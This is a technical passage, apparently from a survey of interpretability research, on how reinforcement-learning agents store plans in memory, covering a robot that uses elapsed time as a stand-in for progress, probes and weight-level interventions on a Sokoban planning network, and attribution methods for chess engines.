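A memory trace can easily suggest the wrong fact, as another expert found. One number in the hidden state changed sign when the green armour came into view, so it seemed to record that the agent had seen the green armour. But that episode had begun with the red armour in view, and in another episode, which began with no armour in view, the number stayed close to zero at the start. The expert concluded that the number recorded seeing either armour. Jaunet and colleagues present the experts' findings as hypotheses that need testing outside the tool.

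### A robot that measured progress by the clock

Even a memory that seems to hold the right fact may instead hold something that is merely correlated with it. Zhang and An (2026), in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, studied a simulated robot that had to pick up a cube and put it down a given number of times, then press a button. The scene looked much the same before each repetition, so the robot had to remember how many it had completed. Its memory was a set of 32 past frames, spaced evenly over the episode and each stamped with its time step, rather than a recurrent hidden state. In ordinary tests, the robot succeeded in 47 of 50 episodes.

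Zhang and An then made the robot stop twice for five seconds. Nothing in the scene changed during these pauses, but success fell to 16 of 50, and in nearly all the failures the robot pressed the button too early. On a second counting task, success fell from 44 to 10. The robot never succeeded when it had to do two or more repetitions. Making it roll its wrist back and forth reduced success as much as making it stand still.

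To find out whether the interruption itself or the memory of it had lowered success, they repeated the pauses but kept those frames out of memory and stopped the time stamps from advancing. The robot stood still exactly as before, but the number of successful episodes returned to within three of its original level.

The robot had learned to treat elapsed time as progress. Its training demonstrations moved at a steady pace, so the time step alone predicted the number of completed repetitions 89 percent of the time on the first task and 80 percent on the second. A probe for the number of repetitions might therefore have scored well in ordinary episodes even if the memory recorded only elapsed time. To support a claim about counting, a probe should be compared with a baseline that uses the time step as well as the current frame, and some test episodes should break the usual link between time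 and progress.

Zhang and An confirmed the explanation by changing only the clock. With no pauses and the same frames, they multiplied the time stamps by 1.5. Success fell from 47 to 18, and in every failure the robot pressed the button too early. When they halved the time stamps, the robot made extra repetitions instead. Tests with long pauses also ruled out that the robot was counting each pause as one repetition. After two pauses of 15 seconds, a retrained version of the policy usually pressed the button after at most one repetition, however many the task required.

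Removing the time stamps did not solve the problem. A policy trained without them succeeded in only 21 of 50 episodes with pauses on the first task and 14 on the second, because frames from the pauses continued to fill places in its memory. In the same set of tests, pauses barely affected a policy with a recurrent memory, which went from 23 successes to 22. But the recurrent memory had given little benefit even without pauses, since a policy with no memory succeeded 18 times.

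## Plans read from and written into a Sokoban network

The Sokoban levels in these studies have four boxes and four targets. The player can push a box but not pull it, so a box pushed into a corner without a target is stuck there and the level can't be solved. Each frame shows the full state of the game, and each move has only one possible result. So if a map of the current frame fails to explain a move, the reason can't be that the frame lacks information, whereas in Pong it could be.

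### Nine layers of computation for each move

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network to play Sokoban and called it a deep repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. A ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose hidden state has the same layout as the board, with a list of numbers for each square. The network computes each square's numbers from the numbers at nearby squares and a pooled summary of the whole board.

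The version that later researchers have studied most, DRC(3,3), stacks three of these layers and runs the stack three times on every frame before it chooses a move. Each run is a tick. If $f$ is one run through the stack, $x_t$ is the encoded frame and $s_{t-1}$ is the hidden state from the previous step, then

$$s_t = f(f(f(s_{t-1}, x_t), x_t), x_t)$$

The network therefore performs nine layers of computation in sequence for each move, and it carries the result over to the next step.

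The DRC learned to play only from rewards, with no built-in rules, simulator or procedure for trying out moves. It received 10 for finishing a level, 1 for getting a box onto a target, −1 for taking one off, and a small penalty for each step. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99 percent of new levels from the standard set. A large network without recurrence solved 96 percent, and an LSTM whose hidden state was not arranged like the board solved 74 percent.

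Guez and colleagues also made a set of medium-difficulty levels. They trained a small DRC, reset its hidden state at every step, and kept only levels that it failed ten times. These levels therefore tend to need more computation than a small network can do on one frame.

### The same frame, a better plan

To test whether extra computation would help, Guez and colleagues made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. Each step gave DRC(3,3) three more ticks of computation on the same frame, and its success rate on medium levels rose by about 5 percent. A simpler LSTM agent did not improve.

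Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC(3,3) and found a similar effect. Six thinking steps raised its success rate on medium levels by 4.7 percent, and the rate declined slightly after 16 steps. The extra steps mainly prevented greedy mistakes. In levels that the agent could solve only with thinking steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them.

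In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to read from the network's hidden state where the agent would later walk and push boxes. They then gave the agent five thinking steps, or 15 ticks, at the start of 1,000 episodes. The decoded plan predicted the agent's later moves more accurately as the ticks went by. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the decoded plan also grew longer. Researchers still dispute whether this improvement amounts to search.

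Bush and colleagues designed a set of levels to show why the extra ticks matter. In each, one box and its target are at the far end of a corridor. A second target is in the corridor's entrance, with a second box beside it. The agent starts next to the second box and can push it straight onto the target, but that blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable.

To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, one when it was 6, two when it was 10 and three when it was 14. In the longest corridors, the decoded path grew backwards from the far end, and the agent's first move changed once the path reached the entrance. The toy corridor agent described earlier, which marks squares back from the exit, works similarly.

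No attribution to the frame can explain the difference between the agent's failure and its success. Let $x$ be the unchanging frame, $s_0$ the hidden state at the start and $s_5$ the hidden state after five viewings. If $y$ stands for the action scores, they change between the first viewing and the sixth by

$$y(s_5, x) - y(s_0, x)$$

Both terms contain the same frame, so the difference comes entirely from the hidden state. If researchers used integrated gradients to explain the change, with the first frame as the baseline for the sixth, the map would be blank, because every pixel's score contains the factor $x_i - x_i'$, which is zero.

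As with the toy corridor agent, a map covering all six viewings could show that the far end of the corridor affects the decision. But the box there was just as visible when the agent had no thinking steps and sealed the corridor. The difference was how many times the network had processed the frame.

A network without recurrence cannot use repeated frames in this way. Taufeeque and colleagues trained one and decoded future box moves from it about as well as from the DRC. But the network computed its plan from scratch on every frame, and the plan did not improve from one step to the next.

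In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) found signs that recurrent agents also continue planning during ordinary play. They trained new Sokoban agents that ran through their layers once per step, and applied Bush and colleagues' probes to two of them. The four-layer agent's decoded plan was more complete at first, but the two-layer agent's plan caught up over the next few steps, and both agents performed almost equally well. In a fully observed game, the hidden state can evidently store unfinished computation as well as facts about the past.

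### Walking in circles

The agent has no thinking steps in ordinary play, but it can get extra ticks by making moves that do not matter. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that their agent sometimes walked in a cycle without touching a box, which they call pacing, even though each step reduced its reward. They recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium levels, and most began in the first five steps.

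Three experiments suggest that training favoured pacing because it gives the network time to improve its plan:

- Six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75 percent of the early cycles.
- When the agent was about to begin a cycle, the researchers made it stand still for the same number of steps. In at least 60 percent of levels, it then took the same path as before for 30 steps or more.
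- They trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The cheaper it was to stand still, the more often the agents did so, while the total number of steps spent pacing or standing still stayed about the same.

The decoded plans fit this explanation too. At the start of a cycle, the plan's accuracy score was 51 percent, compared with 68 percent at similar times in other episodes. The score then rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and 0.60 outside them. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments, because a poor plan has more room to improve and the researchers matched the steps by time, not by plan quality.

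Pacing is hard to explain with a saliency map. A map might show which pixels favoured "left" over "up", but the direction hardly matters. The main benefit of the step is the three ticks of computation that come with it, and any harmless move would have provided those.

### A forecast for every square

Bush and colleagues chose not to use saliency maps because the conclusions can depend on subjective interpretation, as Atrey and colleagues had shown. They looked for a plan in the hidden state instead. They trained their own DRC(3,3) on boards of 8 by 8 squares and proposed that it stores two facts about each square:

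- **Agent Approach Direction** is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never" if it won't.
- **Box Push Direction** is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never" if it won't.

The labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could assign them only after each episode ended. Their simplest probe reads the 32 numbers that one layer holds for one square. It has 160 weights, which leaves it little capacity to work out a plan itself.

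The agent never visits most squares again, so accuracy would be misleading. If the correct answer is "never" for nine squares in ten, a probe that always predicts "never" is right 90 percent of the time. Bush and colleagues used the macro F1 score instead. For each of the five possible answers, an F1 score combines how often the probe is right when it predicts that answer with the share of true cases it finds. The macro F1 score is the average of these five scores, which would be only 0.19 for the probe that always predicts "never".

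As a baseline, they trained the same kinds of probe on the raw frame. Averaging their results for the five answers gives these scores for the network's final layer:

| Fact about the square | What the probe reads | Score from the frame | Score from the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Approach Direction | One square | 0.23 | 0.85 |
| Agent Approach Direction | 3 × 3 squares | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| Box Push Direction | One square | 0.25 | 0.87 |
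| Box Push Direction | 3 × 3 squares | 0.52 | 0.94 |

These probes show that the network has turned the layout of the board into a forecast for each square, in a form that a very simple probe can read. They cannot show that the network has kept information the frame lacks, as a memory probe can in a partially observed game.

The baseline is limited because a single square of the frame contains almost no information about the route a box will take. Its scores roughly doubled when the probe could also read the neighbouring squares, and a more complex probe of the frame might predict many of the moves without using the network. The comparison therefore shows only that the forecast is easy to read from the hidden state.

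When Bush and colleagues drew the forecasts as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The agent's own path had more mistakes than the boxes' routes, mostly where the agent would walk without pushing a box.

Bush and colleagues also changed some levels partway through an episode. When they added a wall across a planned route, the decoded plan changed to go around it. When they removed a wall and opened a shorter route, the plan switched to the new route in three of the five published examples. In the other two, the gap was visible in every later frame, but the old plan remained. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop improving them.

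### Sending the agent the long way round

To test whether the agent follows the decoded plan, Bush and colleagues wrote a different plan into its hidden state. A linear probe has a list of weights $w_k$ for each possible answer $k$. Adding these weights to the numbers the network stores for square $(x,y)$ makes the probe more likely to read that answer there:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

If the network uses the same numbers to plan, its behaviour should change as well.

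The researchers designed 25 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 25 in which it could push a box to its target by a short or a long route. Reflecting and rotating the levels gave 200 of each kind. Without intervention, the agent always took the short route. The researchers added "never" to squares along the short route at every step. They also added a direction to the first square of the long route until the agent had stepped onto it or pushed the box off it. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

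They repeated the test with random weights of similar size to check whether any disturbance would have the same effect. The table gives the percentage of interventions that succeeded:

| Layer changed | Agent's path, trained probe | Agent's path, random weights | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
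| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random weights often worked because each level offered only two routes, so disturbing the short one could be enough to make the agent take the other. Their success rate also varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. The result is clearest for box routes in the third layer, where random weights almost never worked, and weakest for box routes in the first layer.

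At the first step, the frame was the same with and without the intervention, so changing the hidden state alone was enough to change the agent's route. The intervention also affected more than the next move. In the published examples, the plan decoded four steps later followed the long way, although the researchers had written a direction into only the first square of that route.

An intervention could replace thinking steps. In 200 levels similar to the corridor levels, the agent never succeeded without these steps. The researchers then wrote the direction the agent would take to enter the corridor into the entrance square in the network's second layer. The network had not yet extended its plan that far, but with this one addition the agent solved most of the levels.

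Bush and colleagues also compared versions of the network saved during the first fifth of training and found that those with more readable forecasts gained more from thinking steps. This is weaker evidence than the interventions, since readability and the gain from thinking steps could both increase with training for separate reasons.

AI research agents have repeated much of this analysis. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it forms plans, but withheld the original findings and disabled web access. The agents recovered 8.33 of 11 findings on average, and found the results about probes more often than those about interventions. This is not a fully independent replication, because Chung co-wrote the original study and the language models behind the agents may have seen it in training.

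### Box moves fifty steps ahead

Bush and colleagues ran their interventions on levels they designed themselves. Taufeeque and colleagues tested similar probes on the standard set of hard levels, where a greedy strategy usually fails. They trained their network for about two billion steps, eight times as long as Bush and colleagues trained theirs. Each probe read the numbers that all three layers held for a square.

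The probe for box directions predicted at least 90 percent of box moves 50 steps before they happened. The median solution to a level in the standard training set takes 30 steps, so the decoded plan can extend over most or all of a level.

For their interventions, they used a more precise formula. If $h$ is the list of numbers for a square and $p$ is the probe's weights for the desired direction, the new list is

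$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\max(0,\ \alpha - h\cdot p)$$

This raises the probe's score for that direction to a chosen level $\alpha$ if it was lower, while changing the list as little as possible. They also set the scores for the other answers to zero. They tried this on thousands of moments from hard levels and counted how often the agent's action changed as intended.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score (%) | Average causal effect (%) | Best-case causal effect (%) |
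|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Which box moves next | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Which target fills next | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The average counts every attempt separately. In some attempts, the requested push would obviously ruin the level, and the agent tends to resist making it. The best case therefore counts a success if any of the three alternative directions works without ruining the level.

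The best-case figures overstate the effect, because at least one success in three attempts is more likely than success in a single attempt. If each attempt succeeded independently 49.3 percent of the time, at least one of three would succeed 87 percent of the time. The same calculation for the agent's direction gives 20 percent, almost exactly the reported figure. The average is therefore the better measure, and 49.3 percent is still a large effect for changes to a single square on difficult levels.

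The table also shows that a probe's accuracy can be a poor predictor of its causal effect. The probes for the agent's direction and for the next box both had F1 scores above 70 percent, but changing what they read rarely changed the agent's behavior.

Even successful changes often did not last. When the researchers stopped steering the network toward a worse plan, it usually formed a better one and followed that. They suggest that the squares they had not changed still contained information contradicting the new direction. This may also be why Bush and colleagues needed to repeat their changes at every step.

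### The disagreement over the agent's path

Both studies found that the network stores routes for the boxes and that these routes affect its play. Their results on the agent's own path appear to conflict. Bush and colleagues redirected the agent in at least 90 percent of their levels, while Taufeeque and colleagues changed its direction in 7.1 percent of cases.

Level design probably explains much of the difference. In the levels Bush and colleagues built, the agent can take either of two routes to the boxes and still solve the level. In a hard level, the next push largely determines where the agent has to go, and a different step may take it into a wall or away from the box.

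The best evidence for this explanation comes from Taufeeque and colleagues' own network. On a simple level they built with one box and two equally good paths, they used the agent-direction probe to make the agent take whichever path they chose, although the same kind of intervention rarely worked on hard levels. They concluded that the network prioritizes the boxes' directions and uses the agent's directions as secondary guidance. Bush and colleagues had independently suggested that the network plans the box routes first and adds the agent's movements where needed.

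*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study of the same network, supports this account. Instead of using probes, the researchers changed individual channels of the hidden state. A channel is one of the numbers that a layer stores for every square. Changing the channels for the agent's movement redirected it in 53.2 percent of cases, compared with 20.7 percent at best for the earlier probe. They explain that these channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and that they had not excluded the moments when it was pushing one. The probe must therefore explain part of the original low figure, although the new test may also have used easier levels.

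The two groups also changed different amounts of the hidden state. Taufeeque and colleagues changed one square and looked at the action that followed. Bush and colleagues changed many squares at every step and looked at the route over a whole level. Much of their success depended on marking the short path "never". Without those marks, their success rate fell much further for the agent's path than for box routes, though it fell for both. Changing one square more precisely cannot make up for a plan that still points the other way on all the surrounding squares.

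Finally, the two agent probes may not measure the same thing. Taufeeque and colleagues say they use the same labels as Bush and colleagues, but they define the agent's direction as the one it takes *from* a square, while Bush and colleagues define it as the direction from which the agent steps *onto* a square. These differ when the agent turns a corner. If the network mainly stores how the agent will arrive at a square, a probe trained on how the agent will leave could be fairly accurate but still work poorly for changing the agent's path.

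Researchers could separate these explanations by applying both interventions to the same network, in hard levels, at moments when the agent is walking between pushes and has two routes of similar length. If only the broader intervention redirected the agent, the number of squares changed would be the main reason for the disagreement. If both did, the earlier result would have been low mainly because it included moments when the agent had no real choice of path.

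## How the Sokoban network's weights build a plan

A probe can decode "push right" from a square in the network's hidden state, but it doesn't show how the network computed that direction. Researchers fit probes to activations, which change with every board and tick, while the weights that produce them are fixed after training. If researchers can work out from the weights how a direction at one square leads to a direction at the next, their explanation should hold on every board, including ones they never tested.

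In the follow-up study mentioned in the previous section, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to do this for the DRC(3,3) network that their group had probed in 2024. They published the study as both *Interpreting learned search* and *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

### Channels that hold future moves

The researchers inspected all 96 of the network's channels, 32 in each layer, and sorted them into groups:

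| Group | Channels | What the numbers indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | The direction in which a box will leave the square |
| Agent movement | 10 | The direction in which the agent will leave the square |
| Combined paths | 29 | Several directions together |
| Next action | 8 | The move the agent is about to make |
| Objects | 8 | Mostly the targets |
| No label | 21 | Unknown |

Fifty-nine of the network's channels are called path channels. A large positive number at a square in a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box right from that square. Some channels use large negative numbers for this instead.

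To check the labels, the researchers predicted each channel's values from the objects on the board and the moves the agent later made. For box channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.66 with the actual values, compared with 0.21 when they used only the objects. Directly changing the box channels redirected the agent's next action in 86.3 percent of cases, about the same as the earlier probe's best result.

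Two boxes may need to cross the same square in different directions, one after the other. The network handles this by using short-term channels for moves in roughly the next ten steps and long-term channels for moves 10 to 50 steps away. Suppose the agent will push one box right from a square and later push another box down from it. The short-term "right" channel suppresses the short-term "down" channel, but the long-term "down" channel still stores the later move. After the first push, the suppression ends and the later move passes into the short-term "down" channel.

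Another experiment tested whether these channels carry the plan from step to step. The researchers ran the network on the previous frame with an empty memory, then copied the resulting numbers into one group of channels, which erased whatever the group had retained from before that frame. Overwriting the 59 path channels this way reduced the share of medium levels solved by 57.6 percent, while overwriting the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent. Overwriting a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3 percent, so the larger number of path channels explains only part of the difference. Since the frame shows the whole board, the network must have lost unfinished computation.

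### Kernels that extend a path

A convolution kernel is a small grid of weights, here 3 by 3, that determines how one channel's numbers around a square affect another channel's number at that square. The network applies the same kernel at every square on the board. The researchers use the term "plan extension kernels" for the kernels that lengthen a path.

A simplified rule shows how they work. Number the squares in a row from left to right, and let $R_x$ be the strength of "push right" at square $x$ and $D_x$ the strength of "push down" there. At each tick,

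$$R_x \leftarrow R_x + a\,R_{x-1} + b\,R_{x+1} + e_x - w\,D_x$$

where $a$, $b$ and $w$ are positive weights and $e_x$ is the contribution from the current frame. The real network has several channels for each direction and passes these sums through gates.

The term $a\,R_{x-1}$ extends a path forward. A box pushed right from square $x-1$ lands on square $x$, where the agent can push it right again. The term $b\,R_{x+1}$ extends a path backward. If a box needs to be pushed right from square $x+1$, a push right from square $x$ will bring it there. The positions of the kernel's large weights therefore encode a rule of the game, that a push moves a box by one square. Other kernels, with smaller weights, let a path change direction.

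The frame starts the process through $e_x$. The encoder, which first processes the image, has no nonlinear steps, so the researchers could combine it with the next set of weights into single filters of 9 by 9 squares. Some of these filters respond to a target a few squares away in a particular direction. Together, the filters start short path segments at the boxes, the targets and the agent. The frame's contribution also stops a path that reaches a target or an obstacle.

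Each layer can pass information one square further, so a path can grow by several squares in one step. On a 20-by-20 board, paths grew 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four steps.

The last term, $-w\,D_x$, makes directions at the same square compete. Suppose "down" has a strength of 0.52 and "right" has 0.50, and each direction gains half its own strength and loses half the other's at every tick. The gap of 0.02 then doubles every tick, and "right" falls below zero on the sixth. The researchers call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. It operates only among short-term channels, so it doesn't erase moves that the long-term channels hold for later.

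### Two equal routes, tick by tick

The researchers built a board with one box and a target below it and to its right. The agent can push the box down and then right, or right and then down, and both routes are equally good. The plan develops as follows:

| Tick | What happens in the box channels |
|---|---|
| 2 (first step) | The encoder has started both routes. "Down" and "right" are about equally strong at the box. |
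| 3 to 5 | The kernels extend both routes from the box and from the target, in straight lines and around corners. |
| 6 (end of second step) | "Down" suppresses "right" at the box's square. |
| 7 and 8 (third step) | The chosen route finishes growing and becomes stable, while the other one fades. |

"Down" wins because the kernels through which each direction reinforces itself are slightly stronger for "down" than for "right". Nothing on the board favours "down", so a saliency map could score every square accurately and still not show the cause, which is a difference between two weights.

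To test the competition, the researchers set the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels to zero. Both routes then stayed active. This is good evidence that these kernels suppress one of the routes, though the researchers designed the board to have a tie.

The rest of the network turns the chosen route into moves. To push a box down, the agent must stand one square above it, so an agent channel copies the "box down" channel shifted up by one square. Other channels select the direction at the agent's current position and spread it over the whole board, where the output layers read it. Changing these last channels altered the action in about 99 percent of cases, which is unsurprising because they are so close to the output. After each move, the new frame adds a negative contribution at the new positions of the agent and the box, which removes the completed move from the plan.

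### How a dead end erases a path

The kernels that extend a path can also erase it. In the simplified rule, the term $b\,R_{x+1}$ raises $R_x$ when the next square's value is positive and lowers it when that value is negative. Walls produce negative values, so a path that runs into a wall weakens one square at a time, starting from the end at the wall.

Taufeeque and colleagues followed this on a 20-by-20 board. A path growing backward from the target reached a junction where it could continue straight up or turn. It went straight because the kernels for straight lines are stronger than those for corners. Further up it met a wall, turned, and ran into a second wall. Negative numbers then spread back along the path and weakened the option of going straight at the junction. The path that turned there grew instead and met the path coming from the box, and by step 28 the plan was correct.

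The researchers repeated the run but made the numbers at the second wall positive. The bad path no longer faded, and the plan went through the wall.

They then tried the same change on 512 levels. They applied it at moments when part of a plan had lost more than half its strength in one step, just after a neighbouring square had turned negative. Making the neighbour positive prevented the loss in 85.1 percent of cases for long-term channels and 48.9 percent for short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative numbers in short-term channels, such as competition between directions.

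These percentages may overstate the role of the negative numbers. Changing −0.8 to +0.8 removes a negative influence, but it also adds a positive one that could support the neighbouring square no matter what caused its decline. Setting the number to zero would remove the negative influence without adding a positive one.

The project began with a simpler maze-solving network that researchers at FAR AI studied in 2023. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes how that network marked dead ends as negative. If every branch it had filled at a junction was negative, it marked the junction negative too and continued from there. In a maze without loops, this eventually leaves only the path between the two goals. The Sokoban network erases dead ends in a similar way, but it also has to choose between routes that both work.

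### Repairs, other networks and missing pieces

If the account is right, it should also explain the network's failures. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the network's output layers with a small probe so that it could play on larger boards. It could push boxes through long zig-zag corridors on boards of up to 15 by 15 squares but failed on anything larger, however many thinking steps it had. The later study found that it failed because the numbers in the path channels shrink as a path gets longer and fade out after 10 to 15 squares.

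Based on this, the researchers tried to repair the network by multiplying the kernels that update the hidden state by 1.2, and it then solved zig-zag boards of up to 25 by 25 squares. With a factor of 1.4, paths on a large board became stuck in a loop that the network could not erase. Scaling only the path channels' kernels worked less well than scaling all the kernels that update the hidden state, so channels outside the plan may also help to extend it, or the kernels may need to stay in balance.

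The researchers trained four more networks from different random starting weights and found a similar mechanism in them. All four had short- and long-term path channels and kernels that extend paths in both directions, and most also had the pattern of competing directions. In the main network, this pattern appeared after 19 million training steps, less than 1 percent of the total. But all five networks have the same design, and a network without a grid-shaped memory might solve Sokoban differently.

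The account is also simpler than the weights. The clear patterns come from averaging many kernels. When the researchers plotted the kernels between "box down" channels one at a time, many showed the expected pattern but most did not. They also left out parts of the network that seemed less important, including the LSTM's cell state. Replacing what the cell state carried over from the previous step with an average lowered performance by 21 percent.

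More than a fifth of the channels, 21 in all, have no label, and some of these seem to matter mainly on difficult levels. The researchers can't yet explain how the agent decides to leave one box and work on another, why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes which plan it chooses, or why paths tend to grow towards nearby boxes and targets instead of spreading in every possible direction. Building a program from only the parts they describe, and comparing its moves with the network's on ordinary levels, would give a better measure of how complete the account is.

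### The dispute over search

Bush and colleagues concluded that the network performs something close to a parallel search from both ends. In the plans they decoded, routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, and several grew at once. Sometimes the network began an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one, which they took as a sign that it evaluates its plans. Routes also formed on boards without the agent. These are selected examples, and a replaced route could have several causes. Their interventions show that the plan guides the agent, but not how the network compares plans.

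The 2026 study by Du and Chung, in which AI agents investigated a trained Sokoban network, adds little on this point. It checked whether the agents could recover four findings about how plans form: plans improve from tick to tick, the network revises bad routes, several partial plans grow in parallel, and plans grow from both ends. The agents did not discover the last one. They recovered 63.9 percent of the four on average, so they recovered the other three about 85 percent of the time. Missing the last finding is only weak evidence against it, because the agents chose their own experiments and often pursued other questions. The study also didn't test the weight-level account, since its list of findings came from the paper by Bush and colleagues.

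In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues had doubted that the network searches. By their definition, a network that searches chooses between competing plans by their predicted outcomes. They had found no sign of competing plans held at the same time, and two tests for search had failed:

- They trained probes to read the network's value estimate. A probe of the whole board explained at least 97.7 percent of the variation. Probes of single squares explained 41 to 79 percent, and the researchers could see no pattern in them that matched the values of different plans.
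- They compared the number of thinking steps the network needed for each level with the number of positions examined by A\*, a standard search algorithm. The two were only weakly related.

They reported low confidence in their conclusion, and neither test could have settled the matter. The levels that are hard for a network that searches need not be the ones that are hard for A\*. The probes looked for the return the agent expects from the whole level, which need not be the quantity it uses to choose between routes. Averaging the hidden state over the board preserved almost all the information about that return, so the network may be counting the squares in its finished plan, which wouldn't show how it chose that plan.

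Studying the weights answers part of the question. The board with two equal routes shows that the network can hold competing plans at once, and the kernels confirm that it builds them from both ends. The network selects between them through direct competition. On these points the later study supports Bush and colleagues and overturns its own research group's earlier doubts.

Whether the network evaluates its plans is less clear. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the strength of a path acts as a value. Targets raise it, obstacles lower it, both effects spread along the path, and the network chooses the stronger path. But this strength does not measure the reward the agent would get. Each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, so a good value would favour shorter routes. The network usually does choose the shorter route, but only because that route connects first.

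In one experiment, researchers wrote two unfinished routes into the network's hidden state at the start of a level. One was 13 squares long and the other 7, and each lacked its last two squares. The network chose the longer route, which reached the target with greater strength, although it would incur at least 0.6 more in penalties. When the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter one lacked two, the network chose the shorter route.

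The network searches if rejecting blocked routes and keeping the strongest counts as evaluation, but not if evaluation requires comparing the predicted rewards of different plans. The first reading fits the 2024 definition reasonably well, because a path's strength reflects whether the route works, though it is a poor guide to how efficient the route is.

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. That claim depends on treating path strength as a learned goal. Even if it is one, the range of goals is narrow, because the mechanism they describe connects boxes to targets on a grid.

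The network plans a route for each box separately, whereas a conventional Sokoban solver computes the whole board after each push, including the new positions of all the boxes. Each of the network's three layers keeps its own version of the plan. Separate routes can conflict. This may explain why, on one board that Taufeeque and colleagues reported in 2024, the agent tried indefinitely to push two boxes onto the same target.

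## Look-ahead in chess networks that see the whole board

A feed-forward chess network passes the position through a fixed series of layers once and outputs a probability for every legal move. Unlike the Sokoban network, it has no hidden state or repeated ticks in which to build a plan. If attribution to the position still fails to explain a move, the missing part of the explanation must lie in the computation between input and output.

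### A network without past positions

Most of this research uses the network from Leela Chess Zero (Leela), the strongest chess engine built on a neural network. In normal play, Leela combines the network with a tree search, which tries out sequences of moves. Researchers studying look-ahead switch the search off and take the move from a single pass through the network. The network alone still has a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess, far above most amateurs' ratings.

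Leela's standard input includes the last eight positions. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether the history matters by replacing it with zeros, copies of the current position or an invented history. The output usually changed little, but in some positions it changed a lot, for reasons they couldn't identify. They therefore trained the network further until it behaved the same with and without a history, and supplied no past positions in any of their experiments. The retrained network was as strong as the original. Its input contains the pieces, the castling rights and a few similar facts, so attribution to the board can cover practically everything it uses.

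### Scoring the pieces behind one move

Removing a piece and measuring the change in an engine's output works poorly in chess, because almost every piece affects how good the position is. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) describes a position where the engine Stockfish moves a bishop to b6 and traps Black's queen and rook. White's own queen has no part in the trap, but removing it makes every move worse, so older methods give it a high score. Removing a black pawn on c6 leaves the trap intact but makes a different bishop move attractive, which also raises the pawn's score under older methods.

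Their method, SARFA, which Huber and colleagues later included in their comparison on Atari games, sets two criteria. Removing the piece should specifically hurt the chosen move, and it should not rearrange the engine's preferences among the other moves. Let $s$ be the position, $s'$ the position without the piece, $Q(s,a)$ the engine's value for move $a$, and $\hat a$ the chosen move. The first criterion compares the chosen move's share of the total before and after the removal:

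$$\Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a), \qquad P(s,\hat a)=\frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}$$

For the second, the method computes the same kind of shares among the other moves only. If $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these shares after and before the removal, which is zero when they stay the same, then $K = 1/(1+D)$. The piece's score is the harmonic mean of the two quantities:

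$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

Suppose the chosen move has a value of 5 and 30 other moves have a value of 0. If removing a piece lowers every value by 2, the piece scores 0 because the shares don't change. If removing it lowers only the chosen move's value, to 0, the piece scores 0.89. If removing it only raises one alternative to 5, the piece scores 0.33, compared with 0.55 if $K$ stayed at 1. The second criterion therefore reduces an irrelevant pawn's score but doesn't bring it to 0.

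Puri and colleagues tested the maps on 100 chess puzzles, each with one correct move. Three players with ratings above 2,200 marked the pieces that mattered for that move, and a majority vote settled disagreements. SARFA's scores separated marked from unmarked pieces with an area under the curve of 0.92, which means a randomly chosen marked piece would score higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one 92 percent of the time. The figure stayed the same after the researchers removed a random unimportant piece from each position.

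They also gave 15 puzzles to 40 weaker players, with one of three kinds of map or with none:

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 77.5 s |
| SARFA | 72.4% | 67.0 s |
| Score of Greydanus and colleagues | 40.8% | 71.0 s |
| Fall in the chosen move's value | 24.6% | 102.3 s |

The paper's text describes the last kind of map as marginally better than no map, which contradicts these figures. The SARFA result is good evidence that SARFA's maps mark the pieces a solution depends on. It is weaker evidence of how the engine found the solution, because each map explained the winning move and so acted as a hint.

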